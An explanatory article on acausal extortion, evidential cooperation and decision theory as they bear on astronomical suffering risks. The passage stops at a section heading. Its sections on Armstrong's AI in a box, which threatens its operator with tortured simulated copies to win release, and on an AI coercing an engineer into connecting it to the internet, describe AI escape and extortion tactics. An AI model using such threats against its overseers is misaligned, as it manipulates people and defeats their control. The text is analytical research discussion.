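# Acausal extortion and evidential cooperation in large worlds as factors in suffering risk

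## Suffering risks, threats and decisions that are correlated without contact

Acausal extortion and evidential cooperation in large worlds are ideas from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Both concern agents that can reason about each other but can never communicate or physically affect each other. In acausal extortion, an agent concludes that a distant agent would do harm unless the first agent behaves in a certain way, and it gives in even though nobody sent a threat. In evidential cooperation, an agent promotes the values of distant strangers as well as its own, because its choice to do so is evidence that strangers who reason similarly have made the same choice. Both ideas are relevant to preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, since an agent could threaten to create suffering and distant strangers could help to prevent it.

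### Suffering risks and the views that put them first

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering that is astronomical in scale and large relative to the suffering expected in the future. The comparison includes only suffering that people could do something about. This wording goes back to *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works mainly on such risks. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) instead requires suffering to exceed current levels by several orders of magnitude. Baumann does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has already come about, even though DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, puts the toll of meat production at about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

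A future can contain both enormous happiness and an s-risk. The Center's essay gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. This event is an s-risk but hardly an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, also includes such mixed outcomes but notes that whether they are disasters is a question of value.

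That question divides people who agree on the facts. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) describes suffering-focused views as giving foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. Some of these views permit an act that adds to suffering if it also secures a much greater amount of good, while others rule it out however much good it secures, at least when the suffering is bad enough.

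People with this kind of view have a reason to work on s-risks before extinction risks. Preventing extinction makes a long future more likely, but it often does little to make that future better. The Center compares it to buying tickets in a lottery over all the ways the future could go, a few of them utopian and some of them terrible. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on the expected ratio of happiness to suffering in the future and on the buyer's moral exchange rate, meaning how many units of happiness it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. If the expected ratio is 100 to 1, a buyer with an exchange rate of 1 should want as many tickets as possible, and a buyer with an exchange rate of 1,000 should want none. The Center thinks the ratio is above 1, perhaps well above it when one weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally, but it rejects the million to one that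 some effective altruists have suggested. It advises suffering-focused people to reduce the number of terrible tickets and to cooperate closely with those trying to prevent extinction.

Knutsson reaches a similar conclusion without adding anything up. He argues that it is especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, to give someone else a pure benefit, meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. So measures against extinction should generally not also raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

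DiGiovanni acknowledges some arguments against prioritizing s-risks. The worst s-risks look much less likely than extinction, and a person unsure about ethics might want humanity to survive so that it can think longer about what matters. DiGiovanni responds to the second point by arguing that in futures with s-risks, people who would act on such reflection have often lost control, so survival alone does not preserve the option of acting on it.

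### Where the suffering would come from

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when an agent's most efficient way to achieve a goal happens to involve suffering. Factory farming is a small-scale example, and a future civilisation that ran vast numbers of detailed simulations for research might cause suffering to the minds inside them. Natural s-risks arise without a powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and similar lives could exist on many planets, though Baumann worries less about this category because nobody has observed any alien life.

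Agential s-risks involve deliberate harm. The obvious motives are sadism, hatred of an outgroup and revenge, but an agent can also harm others deliberately without enjoying or valuing the harm. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists "negative-sum strategic interactions" among the sources of agential s-risks. Baumann mentions parties to an escalating war who threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield. DiGiovanni writes that advanced AI systems with different goals might likewise create suffering as a tactic after failing to compromise, even though none of them has suffering as a goal in itself.

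Compassion is a weakness in such a conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a side indifferent to suffering can extort a side that cares about it by threatening to cause it. The indifferent side would have nothing to gain from causing that suffering if the other side did not mind.

### Threats and trades

Trades and threats both propose an exchange, but they differ in what the person making the offer would do if no deal were possible. A trade leaves both parties better off than if each had pursued its own aims. A farmer who offers to sell firewood would otherwise keep it, and the neighbour would be no worse off than before. A threat is an offer to refrain from something that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do. A farmer who demands a fee for not burning down a neighbour's barn would have no reason to burn it if no deal were possible, because arson takes effort,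 risks prison and benefits the farmer only if the neighbour is frightened into paying.

Suppose the threatener demands 5 from the neighbour in return for not burning the barn. If the neighbour pays, the threatener gains 5 and the neighbour loses 5. If the neighbour refuses and the threatener burns the barn, the threatener loses 1 and the neighbour loses 10. Without the threat, neither would gain or lose anything. So the threatener gains only if the neighbour pays, while the neighbour loses in both cases. When the threat is to cause suffering on a huge scale, most of the danger lies in the case where the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

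Deciding what would have happened without a deal can take some judgement, because a trade and a threat can involve the same visible harm. Suppose a factory owner pollutes a river and offers to stop for a fee. The offer is a trade, however unpleasant, if the owner pollutes because clean production costs more, but it is a threat if the owner built the factory in order to collect the fee.

### Two cases from decision theory

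Threats and trades normally require contact. To understand why someone might think otherwise, readers need to know about a dispute over rational choice. It began with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the player chooses, a very reliable predictor forecasts the choice. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

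Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal consequences. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the boxes. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, taking that box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any *p*. Under CDT, the player should therefore take both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a player who takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000, and a player who takes both can expect $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, and with these prizes it does so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Philosophers have not settled whether this is the right choice. Defenders of CDT argue that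 the opaque box is already full or empty when the player chooses, so a player who takes only that box gives up $1,000. Defenders of EDT reply that players who reason this way usually end up with only $1,000.

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking only one box, but for a different reason. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If the predictor worked by modelling the player, the procedure ran once in the model and runs again when the player chooses, and both runs give the same answer.

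EDT and FDT can recommend different actions when a correlation does not come from a shared decision procedure. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for chess and a heart disease, and that chess itself is harmless. Playing is then evidence of having the disease, so a simple application of EDT recommends not playing. FDT recommends playing, because the gene does not run the player's decision procedure. Many defenders of EDT deny that it recommends against playing, because someone who has already noticed her taste for chess learns nothing more about the gene by playing.

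An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation. A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how this differs from ordinary EDT. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. A player who sees the million and then applies EDT will take both boxes, because she already knows what they contain and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. A reliable predictor foresees this, so such a player will rarely see the million. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000, because that policy looked best before it saw the boxes. FDT in its usual form is updateless, and a follower of EDT can also adopt updatelessness.

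The second case, from *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024), is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, with no predictor. You can defect by pressing a button that gives you $1, or cooperate by pressing one that gives your copy $2. The copy has the same two buttons. Neither of you sees the other's choice beforehand, you will never interact again, and you care only about your own money. Each cell gives your payoff first and the copy's second.

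| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| **You defect** | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

You are $1 better off defecting whatever the copy does, so CDT on its standard reading recommends defecting. But an exact copy in the same situation will do as you do, so you either both cooperate and get $2 each or both defect and get $1 each. EDT and FDT therefore recommend cooperating.

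If the other player is an imperfect copy who makes the same choice as you with probability *q*, whichever choice that is, then under EDT the expected value of cooperating is 2*q* dollars and that of defecting is 1 + 2(1 − *q*) dollars. Cooperating is therefore better only when *q* is above 0.75, which is a demanding condition for two strangers.

### Why the size of the universe matters

The argument for cooperating with a copy requires the two decisions to be correlated, meaning that learning one changes the probability of the other although neither causes the other. Distance does not matter, so the argument applies equally to a copy in another galaxy and a copy in the next room. However, few people have a copy anywhere on Earth, and the correlation between two randomly chosen agents may be very weak.

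Large numbers could make up for weak correlation. Suppose that cooperating costs you $1 and raises the probability that any given stranger cooperates by 0.001, and that each stranger who cooperates is worth $2 to you. With one stranger, the expected gain is a fifth of a cent. With a million strangers, it is $2,000. Among other things, this calculation leaves out the possibility that some of those strangers share your values and would have served those values better by defecting. It also depends on the correlation being real. Still, it shows why anyone interested in correlated decisions would care about cosmology as well as small experiments such as the donation game of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

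The observable universe is only part of what exists, and because space is expanding, a traveller who left Earth at the speed of light would never reach most of it. Chi and Aldred list three hypotheses on which the whole contains an enormous or infinite number of agents:

- Space is infinite, in which case one would expect infinitely many civilisations.
- Eternal inflation is true. On this account of the early universe, ours is one bubble among many.
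- The Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and there is a very large and growing number of parallel branches.

Any one of these would be enough, but the support for them is uneven. For infinite space, Chi and Aldred cite an analysis that gives a probability of either 98.6 or 46.2 percent that the universe is exactly flat, depending on the starting assumptions, and Aldred regards those results as contentious. Even a flat universe could be finite if space closes up on itself. If the universe is finite and there are no bubbles or branches, Chi and Aldred disagree about whether it is likely to hold enough agents. Everett branches would supply plenty of close counterparts, but people very similar to us probably want much the same things already, so we have less to gain by cooperating with them. The premise that the universe contains many agents who reason in similar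 ways and can never meet seems reasonable to grant, but it is not established.

A large universe matters in this way mainly to agents with universe-wide values, meaning that they care about what happens everywhere, including places they can never reach. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, a co-author grants that the argument assumes such values and would have much less practical force without them. Many people who want to prevent suffering do hold these values, at least on reflection, since it is hard to see why agony should matter less because it is far away, but they have usually had no reason to act on them. Baumann takes the ordinary position that suffering in an unreachable region is regrettable but that worrying about it is no use, though he concedes in a footnote that, on some decision theories, correlated decisions might let us have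 an effect there.

If that is right, it gives people with suffering-focused views reason for both concern and hope. An agent that responds to what distant agents would do may give some of them a reason to threaten suffering, as in Roko's basilisk, an internet thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to build it. The same responsiveness might also give distant agents a reason to prevent suffering in places nobody from Earth could ever reach, in return for some consideration of their values here.

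## How a threat could work without any contact

If a farmer threatens to burn a neighbour's barn unless he is paid, the neighbour knows who wants the money and how much, and can ask around about whether the farmer keeps his word. In acausal extortion, the target has to work out from general knowledge which agent would threaten it, what that agent wants and how it would respond if the target refused. The threatener has to foresee that the target will work all this out.

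### The steps of an acausal threat

Suppose an AI in one part of the universe wants as many monuments as possible, wherever they are. An agent in another part, which the AI can never reach, wants to prevent suffering everywhere. The AI would like to frighten this agent into building monuments.

To threaten a target it cannot contact, the AI first has to model that target. It needs to know both that the target hates suffering and whether the target would behave differently if the AI had a policy of punishing refusal. A target that never thinks about distant agents would behave the same either way, so threatening it would be a waste of effort.

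The target has to model the AI in turn, which means picking it out from all the other possible agents. Another AI might punish anyone who built monuments. A commenter under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* compares this problem to the standard objection to Pascal's wager, that a person can't know which god to bet on. The demands of all possible threateners might not cancel out exactly, since some kinds of agent may be more common than others, but the target would have to know which kinds.

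Next, the AI has to adopt a policy of causing suffering if the target refuses and not causing it if the target complies. If the AI would cause the suffering anyway, the target has no reason to comply. The AI therefore needs to observe or predict what the target does. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a target that can pretend to comply is less attractive to threaten. The AI also has to stick to its policy after a refusal, when causing the suffering uses resources and can no longer change the target's decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised one of the alternatives to CDT, called this the most blatant obstacle in a 2014 statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints. A threatener that follows CDT and has not bound itself in advance would not carry out the threat, but an updateless threatener might if the policy looked best before it learned of the refusal.

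The target then has to infer that the AI has this policy. Yudkowsky notes that the AI would much prefer to be believed without using any resources to cause harm. Ordinary extortionists can prove that they are serious by carrying out part of the threat, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that this does not work when the harm lies in the distant future. A commenter objects to Yudkowsky that actual torture might still be worth the resources if it made compliance slightly more likely. That is correct only if the target's belief depends on what the AI actually does, as it would if the target could read the AI's code. A target that merely imagines some hostile AI would believe the same thing whether or not the AI ever hurt anyone, so the AI would gain nothing by following through.

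Finally, the target complies or refuses, and if it refuses, the AI carries out the threat or drops it. Suffering results if the AI thought compliance was likely enough to make the threat worth trying, but the target refuses and the AI carries it out.

These steps would never finish if the AI had to simulate the target simulating the AI, and so on. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, argues that agents could avoid this problem by writing proofs about each other. One of his examples is Payor's lemma, which states that if one can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, where □*x* means "*x* is provable", then one can prove *x*. The derivation takes six lines. Let *x* be the statement that two agents both keep a bargain. If each agent keeps the bargain when it finds a proof that *x* is true if provable, then both keep it without simulating each other.

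Critch has in mind agreements that both sides want, but a target of extortion has no such interest in completing the proof. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would put in that much effort just to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out the threat.

Better modelling does not clearly favour the threatener either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's code perfectly. The threatener might see that the target will refuse and give up, or the target might see that the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat and give in. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this idealised case, and the outcome depends largely on policies of refusal, which the next section examines.

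### Punishment by a later agent

An agent could punish people for what they did before it existed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has an example in which the threatener does speak to the target. An advanced AI demands that an engineer, Bob, connect it to the internet. It threatens that if he refuses, it will look for another way to take over the world and kill him if it succeeds, although it would otherwise have let him live. According to the essay, the AI probably could not make this threat credible, because after taking over it would have no reason to bother with Bob. If Bob can destroy the AI, the threat fails, unless a later version of the same system would carry it out.

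In a version without the message, Bob has never spoken to any such AI, but he works out that one may exist some day, that it would have wanted his help, and that it might punish those who didn't help. Roko's basilisk is a threat of this kind.

A target who follows CDT can give in to this kind of threat. Bob's choice comes before the punishment and could cause it, so if he is confident that refusing will get him killed, he should help under CDT. The difficulty is that an AI that does not yet exist cannot bind itself before Bob chooses. By the time it exists, he has already helped or refused, and punishing him cannot change that. To follow through, it would have to be updateless, follow FDT, or have been designed to punish.

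In the discussion under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, the author and a commenter mention another possible motive. The later agent might suspect that it is in a simulation whose owner punishes agents that fail to punish. That would give even a CDT agent a reason to hurt Bob. But the owner would need its own reason to punish, and so would anyone who might be simulating the owner.

The later agent must also be able to harm something the target cares about. That could be Bob himself if he is still alive. If he died long ago, the agent would have to harm his descendants, a reconstruction of him, or strangers whose suffering he would have wanted to prevent.

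### Targets who may be inside a simulation

Stuart Armstrong's *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010) describes a threat that works in the present. An AI on an isolated computer can only exchange text with its operator, Dave. It threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture them unless he lets it out. Dave might not care about copies, but the AI adds that it has put every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, with the same experiences since, and that it will torture only those who refuse. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

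If there are *N* copies and one original, all with the same evidence, it seems natural for Dave to give each an equal chance of being him. The probability that he is a simulation is then *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 50 percent with one copy, 90 percent with nine, and 99.9999 percent with a million.

This threat can work on someone who follows CDT and cares only about himself. If Dave is a simulation, his refusal causes his own torture through ordinary events inside the computer. Let *L* be how bad the torture would be for him and *K* how bad he thinks it would be to release the AI. The expected harm from refusing is *L* × *N*/(*N* + 1). Releasing the AI does damage only if Dave is the original, so the expected harm from releasing it is *K*/(*N* + 1). Under CDT, he should release the AI whenever *N* × *L* is greater than *K*. With a million copies, he should refuse only if he thinks releasing the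 AI is more than a million times as bad as his own torture. He might well think that if the AI would kill everyone, but the AI could respond by claiming to run more copies.

A follower of EDT who cares about the copies would be under even more pressure. The copies will decide as he does, so he would count the torture of all of them as a reason not to refuse.

All of this assumes that the copies exist. An AI that knows Dave only from typed conversation may be unable to reproduce him, and a small computer may be unable to run even one conscious mind. The AI could also be bluffing. Suppose Dave thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that it is running a million copies of him. If being in this situation is no evidence about whether the copies exist, the probability that he is one of them is about 0.1 percent. But some philosophers hold that a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion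 to the number of people who would be in one's own situation if it were true. On that view, the probability that Dave is a copy is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent. How frightened he should be depends heavily on this unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence.

Armstrong's AI contacts Dave, but the story can also be told without contact. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* compares two hypotheses for someone wondering whether to help create a punishing simulator. Under the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in ten thousand ever wonders about this. Under the second, simulators have filled the universe with people wondering about exactly this. They would then be 10,000 times as likely to wonder about it under the second hypothesis as under the first.

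Even so large a factor would not settle the matter, because if you initially gave the second hypothesis a probability of one in a million, you would now give it only about 1 percent. The author also raises the more basic doubt that you may have learned nothing, since exactly one observer is you on either hypothesis. The same argument would support any theory that fills the universe with people having your present thought, which the author concedes may lead to solipsism.

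### Harm in places the target will never reach

The AI that wants monuments threatens to create suffering in its own region, which the target will never visit or observe. It has no power over the target's body and runs no copies of the target, so the threat works only if the target cares about what happens throughout the universe.

The AI, too, must care about what happens in distant regions. If it cared only about monuments nearby, it would gain nothing from monuments in the target's region. It will never see whether the target built any, so it has to act on a prediction of whether the target is the kind of agent that gives in.

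Whether the threat works depends on the target's decision theory. Nothing the target does can affect events in the AI's region, so a target that follows CDT will ignore the threat even if it cares about the suffering there. A target that follows EDT may have a reason to build monuments, because doing so is evidence that the AI predicted compliance and caused no suffering. FDT can give a similar reason, since the AI's prediction depends on the target's decision procedure. But both theories can also support refusing, if a disposition to refuse would have led the AI not to make the threat.

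A large universe may contain many agents who want to prevent suffering everywhere, in which case the AI is threatening all of them at once. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that each target has an incentive to leave the concessions to others, and that the threatener may carry out the threat even after one target gives in, because another refused. Targets who reason alike would have less of this problem, since they would tend to give in or refuse together. A large universe could also contain many threateners, and no target could satisfy them all. The essay tentatively concludes that competing threats work badly, because giving in would mean sacrificing so much that a general policy of refusal looks better.

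### Simulators who bias a reasoner's predictions

In the cases described so far, the target knows that it faces a threat. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that simulators could also influence a reasoner by corrupting its predictions. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has developed the idea further.

The argument concerns an idealised method of prediction called the Solomonoff prior or universal prior. It assigns a weight to every possible computer program, halving the weight for each additional bit of length, regardless of how long the program takes to run. To predict what comes next in a series of observations, it averages the continuations given by all the programs that have reproduced the series so far, according to their weights.

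Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* how predictions made with the Solomonoff prior could be manipulated. Suppose you use the prior to predict what someone will type. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off the keystrokes. Another simulates a simpler universe where intelligent beings have evolved and are simulating ours. If those beings want to influence us, they can output the correct keystrokes until an important decision depends on the prediction, and then output whatever suits them.

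Adding such beings might require very little extra code. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify a version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells obeying a few simple rules, together with a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading the output. He puts the plausible range at 10 to 1,000 bytes. He estimates that describing the situation of someone making an important decision with the Solomonoff prior would take at least a million bytes. The program also doesn't need extra code telling the beings to deceive anyone, since they would come up with that plan themselves.

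*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* relates this to threats through a scenario in which simulators run many copies of a decision maker's world and intervene just after important choices. The decision maker would then predict punishment for choices the simulators dislike. One commenter on the essay argues that an agent cannot escape by switching to a better decision theory, because every decision theory relies on beliefs and the agent's beliefs are already corrupted. Another commenter disagrees because simulators would bother only with agents who respond to them.

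The essay says the argument has some force, although its author used to reject it. The Solomonoff prior does not assume that the predictor is running on a computer. Under this prior, the data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, which is Kosoy's usual example. The prior therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a decision maker. Simulators who are interested only in decision makers can do without most of those bits.

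But the argument also assumes a lot about the simulators. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early. They must care a lot about influencing other universes, have enormous computing power and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. The author guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program could neither use it nor simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense. Real predictors would have to use approximations, and it is an open question whether the argument applies to those. However, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the worry does not depend on this method of prediction.

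### When threatening pays

Even if a threat without contact is possible, an agent will make it only if it expects to gain. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* illustrates the payoffs with Alice and Bob, who have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. She could gain twice as much as she could lose. Bob would lose $1,000 by giving in, but $10,000 if he refused and she pressed the button. Pressing it would also cost Bob 20 times as much as it would cost Alice. The essay suggests that extortion works well only if all three comparisons favour the threatener.

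Whether Alice should expect a profit also depends on how likely Bob is to pay. Let *q* be the chance that the target gives in, *g* the threatener's gain if it does, and *c* the cost of carrying out the threat if it does not. Threatening is better than doing nothing when

*q* · *g* > (1 − *q*) · *c*.

For Alice, *g* is $1,000 and *c* is $500, so the threat pays if Bob gives in more than a third of the time. If the button cost her $5,000, he would have to give in more than five-sixths of the time.

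A threatener can come out ahead even if almost everyone refuses, as long as carrying out a threat takes few resources. Suppose a successful threat brings in *g* = 100 units of resources, carrying out a threat uses *c* = 1 unit, and *q* = 2 percent of threats succeed. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 threats, 20 succeed and bring in 2,000 units. The threatener carries out the other 980, which uses 980 units and leaves a net gain of 1,020. The table shows the break-even point for other values of *c*.

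| Gain *g* | Cost of harm *c* | Threatening pays if *q* is above | Threats carried out at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |

If harm takes few resources to inflict, refused threats become the main source of suffering, because there can be a great many of them for each threat that succeeds. Threatening everyone can be worthwhile even if only a small minority gives in, as long as the threatener cannot tell in advance who will.

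The condition leaves out two things that make acausal threats less attractive. The first is the cost of modelling how the target thinks. In the illustration, the threatener makes an average profit of 1.02 per threat, so it would lose money if modelling each target cost more than that.

The other is the option of bluffing. A bluffer never incurs *c*, so if it persuades a fraction *b* of its targets, it gains an average of *b* · *g* per threat. With the same numbers, bluffing yields more than a genuine threat if *b* is above 1.02 percent. Genuine threats are therefore worth making only if targets can tell them from bluffs fairly well, and a target that knows nothing specific about the threatener probably can't. This is a reason to expect less suffering from acausal threats than the simple condition suggests, at least while targets know so little.

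### Why suffering-focused targets may be especially exposed

A threatener can create suffering from scratch on its own territory, so it doesn't need access to anything the target already has. If the target thinks that simulated minds can suffer, the threatener may need only computers. By contrast, someone who wants to threaten a collector of paintings has to get at the paintings, because making new ones and burning them would leave the collector no worse off.

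Suffering-focused targets may also see almost any demand as small compared with the threatened harm. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses a ratio to compare what the target loses by giving in with how much more it would lose if it refused and the threatener carried out the threat. If Alice threatens Bob but asks for only $10, the ratio is about 0.001, and Bob may pay to be safe. For a target who thinks that no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering, the ratio will be tiny unless giving in would itself lead to such suffering.

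Suffering-focused targets are also hard to reassure. If Dave cared about happiness as much as suffering, a friendly simulator could offset the threat by promising bliss to every copy that refuses. A suffering-focused Dave would not accept possible bliss as compensation for possible torture.

On the other hand, nearly everyone objects to extreme suffering to some degree, so those who give it priority have more potential allies than people with unusual values. They may also control too few resources for a threatener to gain much from them. And since they care about all suffering, they have to count the further threats that giving in would encourage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that paying an extortionist $10,000 can therefore cost much more than $10,000. Giving in unobserved cannot encourage anyone by example, but a threatener that can predict which kinds of agent give in will still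 have more reason to threaten those agents.

### What would make harm expensive

When carrying out a threat costs more, for example because the target retaliates, a larger fraction of targets must give in for threatening to be profitable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and threatening him is profitable only if he gives in more than 71 percent of the time. But a refused threat now does $11,000 of damage to Bob instead of $10,000.

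Bob cannot retaliate against a threatener he can never reach, but the threatener's neighbours can punish the threatener. If a society punishes extortion, every member has less reason to attempt it, even when the victim lives far away. Neighbours who dislike extortion itself would also protect distant targets whose values they do not share.

Causing harm always sets back the threatener's other goals to some extent, because computers that simulate suffering cannot be used to pursue those goals at the same time. The setback is greater if the threatener minds suffering even slightly, and greater still if other agents stop trading with it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also mentions a drawback that requires no contact. Under EDT or a similar theory, an agent's decision to extort others may be evidence that others will extort it. How much this matters depends on how strongly threateners' decisions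 are correlated and on whether an agent can be confident that it will never be a target.

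## When refusing to give in defeats a threat

Refusing to give in to acausal extortion removes the reason for some threateners to threaten some targets. A threatener that is certain of a refusal can expect only to lose the resources it would use to carry out the threat. A common reply to worries about acausal extortion is that nobody has a reason to threaten a rational agent, because such an agent refuses to give in. This reply makes assumptions about what the threatener knows and wants.

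### What the threatener must know and want

If the AI that wants monuments accurately predicts, before adopting any policy, that a target would refuse, it has no reason to adopt a policy of punishing refusal by creating suffering in its own region. The target's disposition to refuse has then prevented the threat. But if the AI models the target crudely and assumes that anyone who hates suffering will build monuments to prevent it, the target's disposition doesn't affect whether the AI makes the threat, and refusing only leads the AI to carry it out.

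Refusal also fails against an agent that wants the harm for its own sake, because a sadist will torture its victims whether or not anyone gives in. A weaker taste for cruelty lowers the share of targets that must give in for a threat to be profitable. Suppose that causing the suffering uses 1 unit of resources but gives an AI satisfaction worth 0.9 units. Its net loss from carrying out the threat after a refusal is then only 0.1 units. If a concession is worth 100 units, the threat is profitable when about one target in a thousand gives in, compared with one in a hundred for an AI that gets no satisfaction from cruelty.

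### Mechanical blackmail

Most of the published argument about refusal concerns ordinary blackmail by someone who can predict the victim. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a case called mechanical blackmail, which it credits to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She writes a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the target to pay. The program then sends the target a letter.

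A target who follows CDT pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A target who follows EDT pays for the same reason, since she has already seen the letter. The blackmailer foresees this and blackmails both. Either target would gladly have paid for a way to commit to refusing before the blackmailer made her prediction.

Under FDT, the target compares what would happen if her decision procedure told her to pay with what would happen if it told her to refuse. If she would pay on reading such a letter, the blackmailer predicts this and sends one, and she loses $1,000. If she would refuse, the blackmailer never starts the program and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses. An updateless follower of EDT also refuses, because that policy looked best before any letter arrived.

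Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09 percent of the time, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. A follower of FDT still refuses, even with a mistaken letter in her hand. Above an error rate of 0.1 percent, she pays. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as a rate at which she would pay, but with these payoffs that must be a slip, perhaps for 0.11 percent.)

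The calculation can be made more general. Let *D* be what a target loses by giving in to a threat and *L* what it loses if it refuses and the threatener follows through. Suppose that a target disposed to give in faces *m* threats on average, and a target disposed to refuse faces *r*. Refusing is the better policy when *r* · *L* < *m* · *D*, which is the same as

*m*/*r* > *L*/*D*.

A disposition to refuse is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the number of threats by a factor larger than the ratio of the harm to the demand. In mechanical blackmail, that factor is 1,000. For a target who thinks the threatened suffering is a million times worse than the concession, it is a million. If the target thinks that no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering, no finite factor is enough, unless giving in would itself lead to such suffering, for example by encouraging threats against others.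 When prediction is imperfect, refusal is thus hardest to justify for suffering-focused agents, and FDT does not imply that they should refuse regardless.

### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use another case from Soares and Fallenstein, called XOR blackmail, to argue that EDT makes agents exploitable. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. The letter explains this rule. The name comes from XOR, the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

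Once she has the letter, paying means that she has no termites, and refusing means that she does. A follower of EDT prefers the news that she has no termites, so she pays. But paying has no effect on whether she has them. Suppose that 1 percent of houses have termites. An agent disposed to pay loses $1,000,000 in that 1 percent of cases, when no letter comes, and $1,000 in the other 99 percent, for an average loss of $10,990. An agent disposed to refuse loses $1,000,000 in the same 1 percent of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average loss of $10,000.

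A follower of CDT refuses because paying would not get rid of any termites, and a follower of FDT refuses because her decision procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. A follower of EDT pays even with perfect self-knowledge, so the usual defence of EDT, that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more by acting on them, does not help here. She can avoid paying by becoming updateless, because refusing is the cheaper policy when judged before the letter arrives.

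XOR blackmail isn't really a threat, since the predictor harms nobody, and an agent in an unreachable region could not send the letter. But a purely acausal threat raises a related problem for EDT. While the target is unsure whether any distant AI has adopted a policy of punishment, its refusal is evidence that such an AI would have foreseen the refusal and not adopted the policy. The target can then reason much as it would under FDT. If it becomes convinced that the AI has adopted the policy, refusing is evidence only that the suffering will happen. A follower of EDT may therefore want to stop thinking about distant threateners before it becomes convinced. Yudkowsky and Soares list paying to avoid information among the faults of EDT.

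| | CDT | EDT | FDT or updateless EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical blackmail, after the letter** | Pays | Pays | Refuses if the blackmailer predicts well enough |
| **XOR blackmail, after the letter** | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| **Inferred threat by an unreachable agent** | Ignores it | May refuse while unsure that the threat exists, gives in once convinced | Refuses if the threatener predicts well enough |

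In the last row, CDT no longer protects the target if the target might be inside a simulation or if a later agent could punish it.

### Refusing when refusal is ruinous

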